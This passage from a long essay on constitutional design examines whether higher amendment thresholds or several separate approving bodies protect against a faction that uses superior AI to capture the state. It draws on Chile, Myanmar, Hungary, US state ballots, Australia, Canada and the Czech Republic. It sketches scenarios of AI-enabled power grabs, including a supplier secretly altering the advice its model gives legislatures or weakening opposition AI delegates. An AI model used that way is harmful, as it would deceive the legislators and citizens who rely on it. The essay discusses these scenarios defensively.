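Even partial automation makes a difference. In Cason and Mui's repeated games, the average rate of successful resistance to a ruler who favoured one group ranged from about 8 to 27 percent, mostly below the 25 percent in the first row. At *m* = 25 percent, none of those averages would have been enough. Citizens' incentives would also change, because they would probably gain less from a challenge that left the ruler with a quarter of the proceeds.

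Ordinary citizens can also bring down a ruler indirectly. In Desierto and Koyama's model in *The political power of civil society*, people without political office can't depose a ruler themselves, but their discontent makes the country harder to govern. If governing becomes hard enough, people who do hold political power defect to the opposition. Groups that include both ordinary citizens and political insiders are the most effective. Automation would weaken this route if machines kept hospitals, ports and tax offices running through a strike, because insiders would then have less reason to defect.

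A government's need for taxes also gives its citizens leverage. In a study of England after the revolution of 1688, quoted on the Hoover Institution's educational site PolicyEd, Douglass North and Barry Weingast write that constant fiscal strain had led rulers to break their agreements, and that the settlement after the revolution gave Parliament a central role beside the Crown. A ruler who needs taxes has a motive to seize property, but also a reason to bargain with the people who own it. Revenue from AI might remove both. A government that drew most of its income from a few data centres could leave its citizens' savings alone and still have little need for their consent.

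If private companies owned the data centres, the government would depend on them for that income instead of on millions of taxpayers, and they could demand a great deal in return. A ruler with an automated army would still need people to maintain it and supply it with power. These groups could refuse to cooperate. They would be much smaller than an army or an electorate, so they could coordinate more easily, but a ruler could also buy them off more easily.

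### AI in many hands

AI could also strengthen the citizens. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall, a political economist at Stanford, imagines giving everyone an AI delegate that follows council meetings, files comments with public agencies and tracks what representatives do between elections. Hall wants to make representatives more faithful, but such delegates could also help both groups in Weingast's game. They could spot a transgression early, explain to B why B would be next, and find out how many others were willing to resist before anyone took a risk.

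A faction's opponents can't count on AI to give them reliable advice. Hall had an AI system recommend votes on shareholder proposals, and its advice matched that of professional advisers quite well until small changes in the wording reversed it. A faction drafting its own amendment could test thousands of wordings on the systems its opponents use. Opponents can't count on AI agents to coordinate well either. When Hall asked agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they accomplished almost nothing of substance.

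Hall also stresses that users don't own their agents. The company that built the model can change how it behaves at any time, and it is unclear what an agent would do if a user told it to file a complaint against that company. Hall considers AI more centralised than the printing press because a publisher could not alter a book after somebody had bought it. Even if AI were widely spread, a faction that controlled the system running all of an opposition party's AI delegates could make them slower, blander or less suspicious when the party most needed them.

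Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which gives them more control over it. The developer can't withdraw or secretly change a copy that somebody else already has. How much protection this gives depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones.

### How far behind rivals could fall

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall expects citizens' AI to run on infrastructure that a few private companies own and operate. Thresholds might still hold with so few developers if their models were similarly capable, because an opposition party could then buy AI about as good as the government's.

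It could also download an open-weight model. If that model trailed the best one on sale by three months, the lag might matter in the final weeks of a campaign, but it would be much smaller than a lead no rival could match. If the lag were several years, the faction could fight an election and complete most amendment procedures before its rivals caught up.

However, a comparison with models on sale leaves out models that developers are still using only internally. If a company kept its best model to itself for four months before releasing it, the party with the open-weight model would really be seven months behind. Training their own systems on a public model's answers helps rivals keep up, but they can't do this with a model they can't query. If AI speeds up AI research, a seven-month gap will also represent more progress than it does today.

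Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. Two parties might have the same model, but one could afford to run ten thousand copies and the other only fifty. Downloading the model is free, but running it takes chips and electricity, and a faction that controlled most of a country's data centres would have far more of both. General tests don't show how good a model is at finding the one legislator who might change sides, either.

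Even an equal race among AI developers protects a constitution only if rival factions can use the AI they build. Companies competing for customers will probably sell to both the government and the opposition. But if they all depended on the government for licences, electricity or contracts, it could pressure them to stop serving its opponents. The opposition would then have to rely on an open-weight model and whatever computers it could still rent.

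## The case that higher thresholds protect whoever has already captured the state

One response to AI is to raise thresholds while rivals can still keep up with one another. In the invented parliament of 200 seats, a three-quarters rule would have required 150 votes, and the faction had only 134. But if the faction got past the higher rule anyway, or took control without amending anything, its opponents would need 150 votes to undo what it had done.

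Opponents would probably find the required votes harder to get than the faction did. A threshold is the same number of votes for everyone, but a faction whose AI is better at finding votes can reach it more easily. Going from 134 to 150 votes might take the faction two more data centres. Opponents without such AI, competing under electoral rules that the faction wrote, might never reach 150. A higher threshold could therefore hold back the weaker side more than the stronger one. The effect of AI is conjecture, but rulers have used thresholds this way for decades without AI.

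### Chile's slow repairs

The Chilean sociologist Manuel Antonio Garretón used the term *authoritarian enclaves* for powers or privileges that departing or dominant rulers place beyond the reach of later ordinary majorities. General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote Chile's constitution in 1980. It stayed in force after Pinochet lost a 1988 plebiscite on his continued rule and an elected president took over in March 1990. Four devices kept the new majority from changing much of it.

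| Device | How it worked | When Chile changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment quorums | Three-fifths of each chamber for most amendments, two-thirds for chapters on subjects such as rights and the armed forces | 2022, to four-sevenths |
| Appointed senators | Nine senators whom no voter had chosen, four of them former military or police commanders | 2005 |
| Protected commanders | The president could not freely dismiss the heads of the armed forces | 2005 |
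| Two-seat districts | A list won both seats only if it had twice the votes of the next list | 2015 |

With two lists competing, about a third of the vote was enough to win one of the two seats, so the right could hold half the elected seats with far fewer than half the votes. The centre-left coalition nevertheless won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the first Senate. If only elected senators had voted, most amendments would have needed 23 votes, one more than the coalition had. The nine appointed senators raised the total to 47 and the requirement to 29, which left the coalition seven votes short and without the majority it needed to pass ordinary laws.

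The devices also protected one another. The coalition needed votes from the right to abolish the appointed senators, but the right benefited from having those senators and agreed to abolish them only in 2005. One common explanation is that centre-left presidents had by then gained influence over who was appointed, so the seats no longer reliably favoured the right.

The later history fits the argument less well. After mass protests in 2019, 78 percent of voters chose to have a new constitution written. An elected convention had to approve the text by two-thirds, and the right held 37 of the 155 seats, 15 fewer than it needed to block anything. The convention approved a draft by the required margin, but 62 percent of voters rejected it in September 2022. A second elected body, in which right-wing parties could reach the required three-fifths on their own, approved another draft, and 56 percent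 of voters rejected that one in December 2023. Pinochet's constitution, heavily amended, is still in force because most voters rejected both replacements, not because of its old quorums.

### Myanmar's missing vote

Myanmar's army designed a simpler enclave. The 2008 constitution lets the commander-in-chief appoint a quarter of the members of each house, 166 of 664 in total, and an amendment needs the votes of *more than* three-quarters of all members. The other 498 members are exactly three-quarters, so an amendment they all voted for would still fail by one vote.

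Myanmar's rule for amending its constitution requires very broad agreement, but it gives the smallest possible blocking minority to army legislators who take orders from one man. Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy won large majorities in 2015 and 2020. The party used an ordinary law to create a new post for her, which got around a clause barring her from the presidency, but its attempt to shrink the army's share of seats failed in March 2020.

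In February 2021 the army seized power anyway. Its position had always depended on its soldiers, but for a decade the amendment rule had let it protect its privileges without using them. A faction with a decisive AI advantage might want such a rule for the same reason, even if it could fall back on force.

### How often outgoing rulers do this

Using data on democracies since 1800, Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo find in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that roughly two-thirds of the countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under constitutions written by the outgoing regime. The tools these regimes used to protect themselves included high thresholds for constitutional change, appointed legislators, electoral systems that favoured them and legal immunities. Democracies that began this way went on to redistribute less than others, and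 their former rulers were less likely to be punished.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold, because a dictator strong enough to set the terms of his exit probably has other ways to protect himself. Albertus and Menaldo also find that countries sometimes escape these constitutions, typically once the old rulers have died or lost influence. That might take longer if a company, rather than an ageing general, had captured the state.

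### Hungary's cardinal laws

In Hungary, a party built an enclave through parliament and then lost an election, and its opponents used the same threshold to dismantle the enclave.

Since the end of communism, Hungary has required two-thirds of the MPs present to pass or change laws on certain subjects. Beáta Bakó explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) that the aim was to make parties compromise over matters such as the courts, elections and citizenship. After 2010, Fidesz renamed these laws *cardinal laws* and extended them to policies that governments normally expect to change, including pensions, migration and some taxes. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, counts around 35 such areas. A party with 110 of the 199 seats could form a government, but it couldn't change policy in any of these areas without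 help from the opposition.

Such a government might not have lasted long either. A three-member Budget Council of Fidesz appointees could veto a budget that increased an already high public debt. If parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president, whom Fidesz had also chosen, could dissolve it, so the governing party could have faced another election within a year of winning one.

Fidesz was still raising thresholds shortly before it lost power. In December 2025 its majority began requiring a two-thirds vote, instead of a simple majority, to declare a president unable to serve. The German broadcaster DW judged at the time that no party was likely to win two-thirds of the seats in 2026.

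Tisza then won 141 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution, helped by an electoral system that Fidesz had redesigned to favour the largest party. With nine fewer seats, it would still have had a comfortable majority but could not have changed the cardinal laws alone. Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, points out that Joe Biden, Brazil's President Lula and Poland's Donald Tusk all replaced illiberal governments without winning a supermajority. Tusk promised the European Union reforms in return for frozen funds, but President Duda's vetoes defeated the plan.

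### What the new majority changed

Hungary's parliament passed the 16th amendment on 15 June 2026 by 135 votes to 50, only two more than it needed. Insight Hungary's *Hungary passes constitutional term limiting how long a PM can serve* (2026) reports that the amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in office. Past terms count, so Orbán can't return to the post. The amendment also cleared the way for dissolving the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created to counter foreign influence, and the foundations to which Fidesz had transferred universities and other public assets.

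The 17th amendment, passed on 13 July, went much further. It ended President Sulyok's term, abolished the Budget Council's veto and brought back a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president. It also ended the two-thirds requirement for laws on tax policy, public finances, state property, farmland sales and the basic rules of the pension system. The law firm CMS notes in *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) that future governments without a supermajority will be able to legislate on more subjects. A Fidesz government without a supermajority would also be able to do this.

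Some of the changes restrain Tisza, since the constitutional judges again choose their own president and can again review tax and budget laws in full. Other changes restrain later governments. The amendment wrote a new National Asset Recovery and Protection Office into the constitution. Two-thirds of parliament elects the office's leaders for six years, and a new cardinal law sets its detailed rules. A later government that thought the office was persecuting its supporters would need a supermajority to abolish it.

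The limit on prime ministers works the same way. I-CONnect's *Term Limits for the Prime Minister* calls a lifetime limit a novelty in a parliamentary system, because it prevents parliament from choosing a particular candidate, however large their majority. If Hungarians elected a Fidesz majority in 2030 and it wanted Orbán back, it would first need 133 votes to amend the constitution. The 17th amendment also bars anyone with 12 years in parliament from standing again. According to Gizińska, this rules out 22 of Fidesz's 52 members.

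### Was it too fast?

The government published the draft of the 17th amendment on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee objected in its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) that Hungarian law requires at least eight days for draft acts. There had been no public consultation on the 16th amendment. Parliament voted on the 17th three weeks after the draft appeared.

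In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, three of the committee's lawyers, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), agree that Sulyok's conduct could justify removing him. But they criticise the government for hardly explaining the step beyond a vague reference to authorisation by the voters, and for calling the amendment transitional when removing the officials who might have blocked a new constitution is not temporary. They also think the amendment did too little, since it kept most of the constitutional judges Fidesz had chosen on its own and left several restrictions on rights in place.

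Other critics worry that if two-thirds of parliament can end a president's term, a later two-thirds can do the same to a prosecutor or an auditor. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, argues that an election can replace a government but doesn't entitle the winner to hollow out institutions. Magyar, whom Heritage quotes, answers that voters gave Tisza a huge mandate to dismantle the system and that not using it would be a betrayal.

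Nóra Chronowski defends Sulyok's removal more carefully in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), accepting it as an exceptional measure for a transitional period. In 2025 Sulyok signed without comment an amendment that allowed ministers to suspend people's citizenship. He appealed to the Constitutional Court and to the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, only when his own job was at risk. Chronowski notes that Fidesz had used the constitution to cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka. OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* reports that Tisza nominated Baka to succeed Sulyok.

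Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his term, as DW reported. The Venice Commission had still not given its opinion in late November. Sereg (2026) wrote at the time, in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, that the commission would take up the matter on 11 and 12 December.

There is also a practical argument for speed. Tisza can count on its supermajority only until the next election, and the officials it wanted to remove could have used up much of that time. Anyone trying to undo an AI-assisted capture might have similarly little time. They would then have to choose between a careful process that might never finish and a fast one that looks much like what the captor did.

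### The next constitution

The drafting process that the government announced in December is slower. Molnár reports that citizens can comment on its rules until 15 January 2027, and that Magyar expects the whole process to take about a year. He has offered a local forum to every settlement that wants one. The planned forty-member body will give the opposition and outside experts a hearing but no veto. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) cites the political scientist Gábor Török, who sees real self-restraint in the plan but also points out that the body can't decide anything and that the government will write the final text.

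That text could change the amendment rule itself. Bakó wants to abolish most cardinal laws, so that a government with an ordinary majority can govern, but make the constitution harder to change. She thinks Hungarian parties now reach two-thirds too easily for the threshold to force a compromise. Besides a higher threshold, she suggests confirming each amendment by referendum or giving a separate constitutional assembly a part in the process. She would also replace the electoral system with a more proportional one, so that a single party would rarely reach two-thirds.

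Her proposal separates the rules of political competition from pension policy, both of which Fidesz had put behind a high threshold. Such a threshold may protect everyone who competes when it applies to the rules of competition, but applied to pensions it mostly protects the policy of whoever last had a two-thirds majority.

### Higher thresholds on American ballots

In the United States, several state legislatures put proposals for higher thresholds on the ballot for 3 November 2026, and voters in two of those states rejected them. According to the North Dakota Secretary of State's *Official Ballot Language for Measures Appearing on the Ballot* (2026), North Dakota's Measure 1 would have required 60 percent of the vote for any amendment to the state constitution, whether proposed by citizens or the legislature. The existing rule is a bare majority. In the unofficial count in Minot Daily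 News' *Constitutional measures headed for defeat* (2026), 56.2 percent voted no.

South Dakota's Amendment L would also have raised the threshold to 60 percent, and it failed too (Wetsch, *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*, 2026). It was the third such attempt by Republican legislators to fail there in eight years, according to the local blog Dakota Free Press (*Republicans Get More Backing for Amendment L/60% Threshold in Smaller Counties*, 2026). The 2018 version would have set the threshold at only 55 percent, and about 54 percent of voters opposed it.

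Republican lawmakers led the campaigns in both states. They told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that constitutions are too easy to amend by simple majority and are amended too often. *Disrespectful for Voters* (Sabino, 2026) describes a different motive, frustration that voters were going around Republican-controlled legislatures. In 2022, South Dakotans expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, through a constitutional amendment that would have failed under a 60 percent rule. More than 50,000 people became eligible.

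These legislators had not captured their states as Pinochet captured Chile, and they needed voters' approval. North Dakota's measure would also have bound the legislature's own proposals, which weakens the charge of self-interest. The charge fits Utah better, where Ballotpedia (2025) describes a proposal to require 60 percent for citizens' initiatives that raise taxes but not for tax measures the legislature puts on the ballot.

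The results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to raise thresholds as a precaution against AI. Voters may suspect that whoever proposes a higher threshold expects to benefit from it, and they may be right. One way to reassure them would be to require the proposal itself to win the share of the vote it would impose on later measures. California's legislature has proposed such a rule for citizens' initiatives. Under such a rule, North Dakota's measure, which needed only a simple majority to impose a 60 percent threshold, would have faced a much harder campaign.

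### Before capture and after it

The counterargument is that easier amendment would also help the next faction. If 100 members could amend Hungary's constitution, Tisza would not have needed a landslide to undo Fidesz's changes, but a future Fidesz with 100 seats could restore them.

A faction that has captured the state doesn't always want a high threshold. While it expects to keep winning, a low threshold serves it better because it can amend the constitution as it likes. El Salvador's ruling party made amendment easier in 2025 and used the new procedure within months. A high threshold becomes useful when the faction fears losing office, as Fidesz did when it protected the president four months before its defeat. Opponents are worst off if the faction lowers the threshold, rewrites the constitution and then raises the threshold again before leaving office.

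Suppose a free state has a chance *p* of being captured in each parliamentary term, and a captured state has a chance *r* of recovering. In the long run, the state spends a share *p*/(*p* + *r*) of its time captured. A higher threshold that halves both chances leaves this share unchanged, but one that cuts the chance of recovery by a larger proportion than the chance of capture raises it. In the table below, which uses invented figures, the higher threshold cuts *p* from 10 to 5 percent and *r* from 20 to 5 percent.

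| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free now, captured after five terms | 28% | 20% |
| Captured now, still or again captured after five terms | 45% | 80% |
| Share of time captured in the long run | 33% | 50% |

A free state does better with the higher threshold for nine terms, or 36 years if each term lasts four years, but a state that a faction already controls does much worse with it from the start. The choice also depends on how far ahead people look, since a country that expects the most dangerous period of AI development to last ten years might reasonably accept being worse off in forty.

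The argument against high thresholds also depends on recovery from capture being possible (*r* above zero). Orbán could lose an election, and the Chilean right eventually had to bargain. If capture by a faction with decisive AI were permanent under any amendment rule, only the chance of capture would matter, and a threshold that halved that chance would be well worth having. High thresholds do the most harm when a faction is strong enough to write the rules but can still lose a later election.

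People may disagree about whether the state has already been captured. Suppose Tisza wrote a four-fifths rule into the new constitution, so that any later amendment needed 160 of parliament's 199 votes. Tisza's supporters would say that Hungary had acted in time to stop the next Orbán. Fidesz voters would see a constitution that their opponents had written and that no one could change without 160 votes.

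## The case for consent from bodies chosen in different ways

Hungary could make its next constitution harder to amend by requiring a second chamber, the county assemblies or the voters to agree, while keeping the threshold in parliament at 133 votes. The argument for this is that several approvals protect a constitution better than one larger majority, because a faction that has won one body still has to win the others. Political scientists call each body whose consent an amendment needs a *veto point*. How much protection a second veto point adds depends on whether the faction can win it in the same way as the first.

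### Madison's two chambers

The classic statement of this case is *The Federalist 62* (1788), which historians generally attribute to James Madison and which was written during the campaign to ratify the American constitution. It argues that a senate doubles the people's security, since anyone plotting to seize power must corrupt two bodies instead of one. It adds that the more the two bodies differ in character, the less likely they are to join in a plot, so designers should make them as different as they can without stopping them from doing ordinary business together.

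Three weeks earlier, Madison had described how to do this in *Federalist, no. 51*. The two legislative chambers should be elected by different methods and be as separate as their shared work permits. Members of one branch of government should have little say over the selection or pay of members of another. Officeholders also need a personal motive to defend the powers of their office. Federalism adds another check because state and national governments watch each other.

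The first Senate fitted this design quite well. State legislatures chose senators for six-year terms, while voters chose the House every two years. Since 1913 voters have elected senators too, and the same two parties contest both houses, so the chambers are more alike than Madison intended.

If a faction has a one in five chance of winning each chamber, and the two results are independent, its chance of winning both is one in twenty-five. Requiring the second chamber's consent therefore cuts the risk by a factor of five. But if whatever wins the first chamber also wins the second, the chance stays at one in five.

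### Fifty approvals

American ratification shows the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose Congress has proposed an amendment, and each of the 50 states agrees to it with probability *p*, whatever the other states do. The chance that at least 38 agree is

P = Σ C(50, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*), summed from *k* = 38 to 50.

The second column of the table gives the results. The third shows how they change if a national mood, equally likely to be favourable or hostile, raises or lowers every state's chance by 20 percentage points. The last column shows the results if all the states decide alike.

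| Average chance that a state agrees | States independent | National mood | All states alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.02% | 11% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 41% | 60% |
| 70% | 22% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 81% | 51% | 80% |

When the average state has a 60 percent chance of ratifying, nearly all the protection comes from states deciding independently. A shared national mood makes ratification about thirty times as likely, even though the average state's chance stays the same. At 80 percent, independence no longer offers any protection, and the defenders' best hope is that the national mood turns against the amendment.

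A faction could therefore defeat the rule in two ways. It could find something that sways all the states together, or it could raise its chance in each state from 60 to 80 percent through fifty unrelated efforts. Requiring many approvals protects a constitution only while each approval is hard to win and the faction's failures are independent.

Second chambers also help. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, and both normally have to agree. If each chamber had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, both would agree only 64 percent of the time, and the chance of at least 38 states ratifying would fall from 81 percent with single chambers to about 5 percent. The real effect would be much smaller, because the same voters elect both chambers, often on the same day. Congress can also send an amendment to specially elected state conventions instead of the legislatures,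 as it did in 1933 to repeal Prohibition. A faction that controlled two-thirds of Congress could choose whichever route looked easier.

A state that has refused to ratify an amendment can vote again, and Article V sets no deadline. If every refusing state votes a second time, again with a 60 percent chance of agreeing, each state's overall chance of ratifying rises to 84 percent, and the chance of reaching 38 ratifications rises from 1.3 to 95 percent. States that refused once would probably be harder to persuade the second time, so 95 percent is probably too high. But Congress has usually allowed seven years for ratification, which is enough for several attempts in most states.

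### The states after November 2026

A single chamber in each of thirteen states can block an American amendment if state legislatures are ratifying it. Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans controlled 28 state legislatures and Democrats 18. In mid-November, with some votes still uncounted, NPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026) reported a likely Democratic lead of 24 to 22. The Republican total includes Nebraska's officially nonpartisan chamber, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Flip State Legislatures* (2026).

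Each party will control one chamber in Georgia, Texas and probably North Carolina, though one close race could still give Democrats effective control of North Carolina's Senate. In Alaska, a bipartisan coalition rather than a single party kept control of the House (Luchs 2026, *The bipartisan governing coalition maintained control of the Alaska House of Representatives*).

On these figures, Democrats would need 14 more legislatures to ratify an amendment alone, and Republicans would need 16. Either party can easily block one. Democrats will control at least one chamber in 27 states, so Republicans would have to win full control of the legislature in 15 of those states before a united Democratic party lost its veto.

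The elections also showed that the states are far from deciding independently. Democrats won at least 12 new chambers, the biggest gain for either party since Republicans took 20 in 2010 (Mulvihill, 2026, *Democrats flip Georgia state House*, Associated Press). They gained seats in nearly every state that voted, including Republican strongholds such as Utah. NPR reports that the Republican campaign committee blamed a national mood and heavy Democratic spending, while its Democratic counterpart credited a national strategy built around state legislatures.

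Even so, the biggest swing in sixteen years gave Democrats full control of only six more legislatures. The states moved in the same direction but started with very different partisan balances. If a faction can move every state by the same amount, ratification depends on the 38th friendliest state, which may be far from agreeing. The dissimilarity between bodies that Madison emphasized is therefore useful even when they tend to move together, provided the swing isn't enormous.

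Some proposals face no such spread of opinion. In 2006, an amendment to let Congress ban burning the American flag passed the House but fell one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a comparative study of amendment rules, reports that all fifty states had signalled they would ratify it. Some state legislators might have thought harder about a binding vote than a symbolic one. If the signals were sincere, though, the state legislatures would not have blocked the amendment, and only the Senate's threshold did.

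Counting states equally also lets the 38 least populous states, which contain only about 40 percent of Americans, ratify an amendment against the wishes of the 12 largest. A faction using economic leverage would have good reason to start with the small states, where a single investment matters more. It would still need two-thirds of the House of Representatives, where seats are allocated by population.

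### Simple majorities in several places

If separate approvals provide most of the protection, a constitution might not need a supermajority at all. *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2023) lists the usual defences of supermajority rules: they stabilise institutions, encourage deliberation, secure consensus and protect minorities. Melissa Schwartzberg, a political theorist at New York University, disputes these defences in *Counting the Many*, arguing that supermajority rules arose to relax unanimity and work badly as a correction to majority rule.

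Melissa Schwartzberg's main objection to supermajority rules is that they give a veto to any minority that is large enough (*Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*, Bullock and Long, 2024). That minority could be powerful, while a vulnerable one may be too small to block anything. When a group has a vital interest at stake, such as an indigenous people's water rights, she prefers a veto confined to that subject. She also thinks that when amendment becomes nearly impossible, judges, instead of voters and their representatives, end up updating the constitution.

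Schwartzberg calls her alternative *complex majoritarianism*. A majority still decides, but not all at once or through a single body. A constitution might impose a delay, require successive votes, or require majorities of the population, of the states and of both houses.

In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, the law professor Eric Posner finds Schwartzberg's position inconsistent because she criticises supermajority rules for favouring existing arrangements and then favours those arrangements by other means. He adds that clubs, companies and charities adopt supermajority rules voluntarily, which suggests that people find them useful.

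Posner's first point is a weak objection for anyone worried about capture, because the rule is meant to make change harder. More importantly, the two kinds of rule stop different factions. A faction with 55 percent of the votes in every institution would win any number of simple-majority votes but lose a single two-thirds vote. A faction with 70 percent of one chamber and 45 percent of a second could amend the constitution of a country with only the first chamber and a two-thirds rule, but under Schwartzberg's system the second chamber would block the amendment.

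Replacing a supermajority threshold with simple majorities in several bodies would protect a country against a faction that has bought or frightened a single parliament. It would also expose the country to a faction whose AI gives it a modest lead everywhere. The American procedure guards against both, since it requires two-thirds of each house and then approval by the states, most of which decide by simple majority.

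### What happened in Australia, Canada and the Czech Republic

Australia's double majority, which requires approval from a majority of voters nationwide and from majorities in most states, is close to what Schwartzberg recommends. Parliament needs only a simple majority to propose an amendment. Between 1906 and 2023, Australians voted on 45 proposals and passed eight.

Of the 37 failed proposals, 32 did not win a national majority. Only the other five failed because of the separate count by states. In 1977, for example, 62 percent of voters supported holding elections for both houses on the same day, but the proposal won only three of the six states.

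Few of these proposals had anything to do with capturing the state. The closest was probably the government's 1951 attempt to gain the power to ban the Communist Party. It won 49.4 percent of the vote and three states, so it failed both tests, but it would have passed both with a swing of less than two points in every state. Both counts used the same ballots, cast after the same campaign, so a faction slightly better at persuasion could have won them together.

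Canada requires approvals that are harder to win together. Most major amendments need the approval of the federal parliament and the legislatures of seven of the ten provinces, which must contain at least half the population. Any four provinces can block an amendment, and so can Ontario and Quebec together, because about 60 percent of Canadians live there. A faction can't ratify an amendment through small provinces alone, as it could through small states in America. Provinces hold elections at different times, and several have governing parties with no federal equivalent, so it is difficult for one party to win approval from seven legislatures.

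Canada's seven-province rule has produced one amendment since 1982. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the federal parliament could not introduce term limits or advisory elections for senators without the consent of seven provinces, and that abolishing the Senate would require the consent of all ten. The Senate is a poor veto point by Madison's standard. The prime minister in effect chooses its members, and it can delay an amendment under the seven-province rule for 180 days but cannot block it.

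A second chamber that voters elect at different times can do more. Czech amendments need three-fifths in both houses. In 2017 the Chamber of Deputies passed an amendment on the right to use firearms by a wide margin, but it fell seven votes short in the Senate, where the Social Democrats were the largest party with 25 of the 81 seats. By 2021 two rounds of Senate elections had reduced them to three seats. A second attempt to put gun rights in the constitution then passed both houses, according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*. The second text was also narrower, guaranteeing armed self-defence within limits set by ordinary law, so the change in membership may not fully explain the different result.

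Czech senators serve six years, and voters replace a third of them every two years. A faction that wins one landslide therefore gains only part of the chamber. It has to stay ahead for several elections, and rivals may acquire similar AI in that time. If its advantage is permanent, staggered elections only delay its victory.

They also delay repairs, as high thresholds do. If such a senate had existed in Hungary in 2010, Fidesz might have needed years longer to rewrite the constitution. But many Fidesz senators would still have been in office in 2026, and Tisza might not have been able to undo the changes in its first summer. Madison conceded that requiring majorities of both the people and the states could sometimes do harm as well as good.

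### What can reach every body at once

No one has measured how a decisive AI advantage would affect several legislatures at once, so we have to infer the effects from how a faction would use it. Persuasion through national news and social media reaches voters everywhere at the same time, including those who elect state legislators. Those legislators can resist a national mood if they have their own sources of support, but fewer can where local newspapers have closed and voters judge them by their party.

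A party machine can control bodies that are formally separate. If the national leadership chooses candidates, pays for campaigns and can end careers, a seat in a second chamber may depend on the same few people as a seat in the first. AI could tighten this control by tracking what every member says and how they vote. Provincial parties that raise their own money and choose their own candidates would be harder to control.

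Deals with individual legislators still depend on local interests. One member wants a hospital and another wants a regulator to leave a factory alone, and a promise that wins votes in a farming state may lose them in a city. A faction's budget also limits what it can offer, because it can't afford to build a data centre in each of the 38 states needed to ratify a US constitutional amendment.

But local politics has always been hard partly because of the labour it takes. Winning fifty legislatures used to require fifty organisations, each with people who knew the members and their districts. A faction with enough AI could run all fifty campaigns at once. The contests would still be separate, but the faction's chance of winning each one might rise from 60 to 80 percent, and separate votes in fifty legislatures would then fail to protect the constitution.

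State governments could also lose their independence by relying on the centre. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) models a central government that can provide useful services to its states but also exploit them. The more a state would lose by leaving, the more the centre can extract, and it treats some states worse than others. If a state's hospitals and tax office ran on AI that the national government controlled, the state might similarly have a lot to lose by refusing to ratify an amendment. The model is about leaving a federation, though, and a state risks less by voting no.

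### One supplier for many legislatures

The least familiar link between these bodies is a shared AI supplier. Legislatures may increasingly rely on AI to summarise bills, and many could buy it from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them, and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. People can still overrule a model's advice, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

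Suppose an amendment contains an obscure clause that lowers the threshold for later amendments. If 50 legislatures read it independently, and each has only a 10 percent chance of noticing the clause, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. That legislature can warn the others. If all 50 rely on the same summary from the same model, the chance is only 10 percent. Even a model that caught such clauses 60 percent of the time would protect the states less than the 50 independent readings would.

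Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made the general point in 2021. In their model, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators who make more mistakes. The example also qualifies Madison's advice to keep bodies unconnected. They should be hard to influence together, but they must be able to warn one another. In Cason and Mui's experiments, private messages helped players resist.

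Buying AI models from different companies would help, though it is unclear how much. Many studies find that separately trained models give strikingly similar answers, so the models may overlook the same clause. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that when researchers choose a different baseline for how independent models would answer, the excess agreement they measure can almost vanish. Separate suppliers offer a clearer benefit against deliberate manipulation, because a company that secretly altered its model's advice would mislead only its own customers.

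Hall, the Stanford political economist, applies classical constitutional design to the suppliers themselves in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). Hall draws three principles from the Roman republic, the English settlement after 1688 and Frederick the Great's Prussia: power must be divided, those who hold it must have reasons to respect its limits, and institutions must outlast their founders.

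Hall argues that, by these standards, the document the AI company Anthropic calls a constitution for its model Claude is not one. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Yet Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Hall wants outside bodies to enforce limits on AI companies and to have a say in changing those limits. As a first step, Hall suggests an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and deployment decisions, and perhaps the power to delay a release by 90 days.

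Hall's proposal concerns AI companies rather than amendment rules, but it suggests how to treat a company that supplies many legislatures. An outside board could inspect changes to the model those legislatures use and check that the model describes a pending amendment the same way to supporters and opponents. The company must not be able to dismiss the board or rewrite the board's contract, and a national government seeking the amendment should not choose the board's members. Hall also argues that such limits have to be in place before a company gains a decisive lead, because afterwards it may be strong enough to refuse them. State legislatures would have the most bargaining power before signing contracts, when they could still choose another supplier.

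## How far AI persuasion can move voters

In the hypothetical 200-seat parliament, the party's AI persuaded 3% of voters to switch sides. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people, which provides some evidence on whether a swing of that size is realistic.

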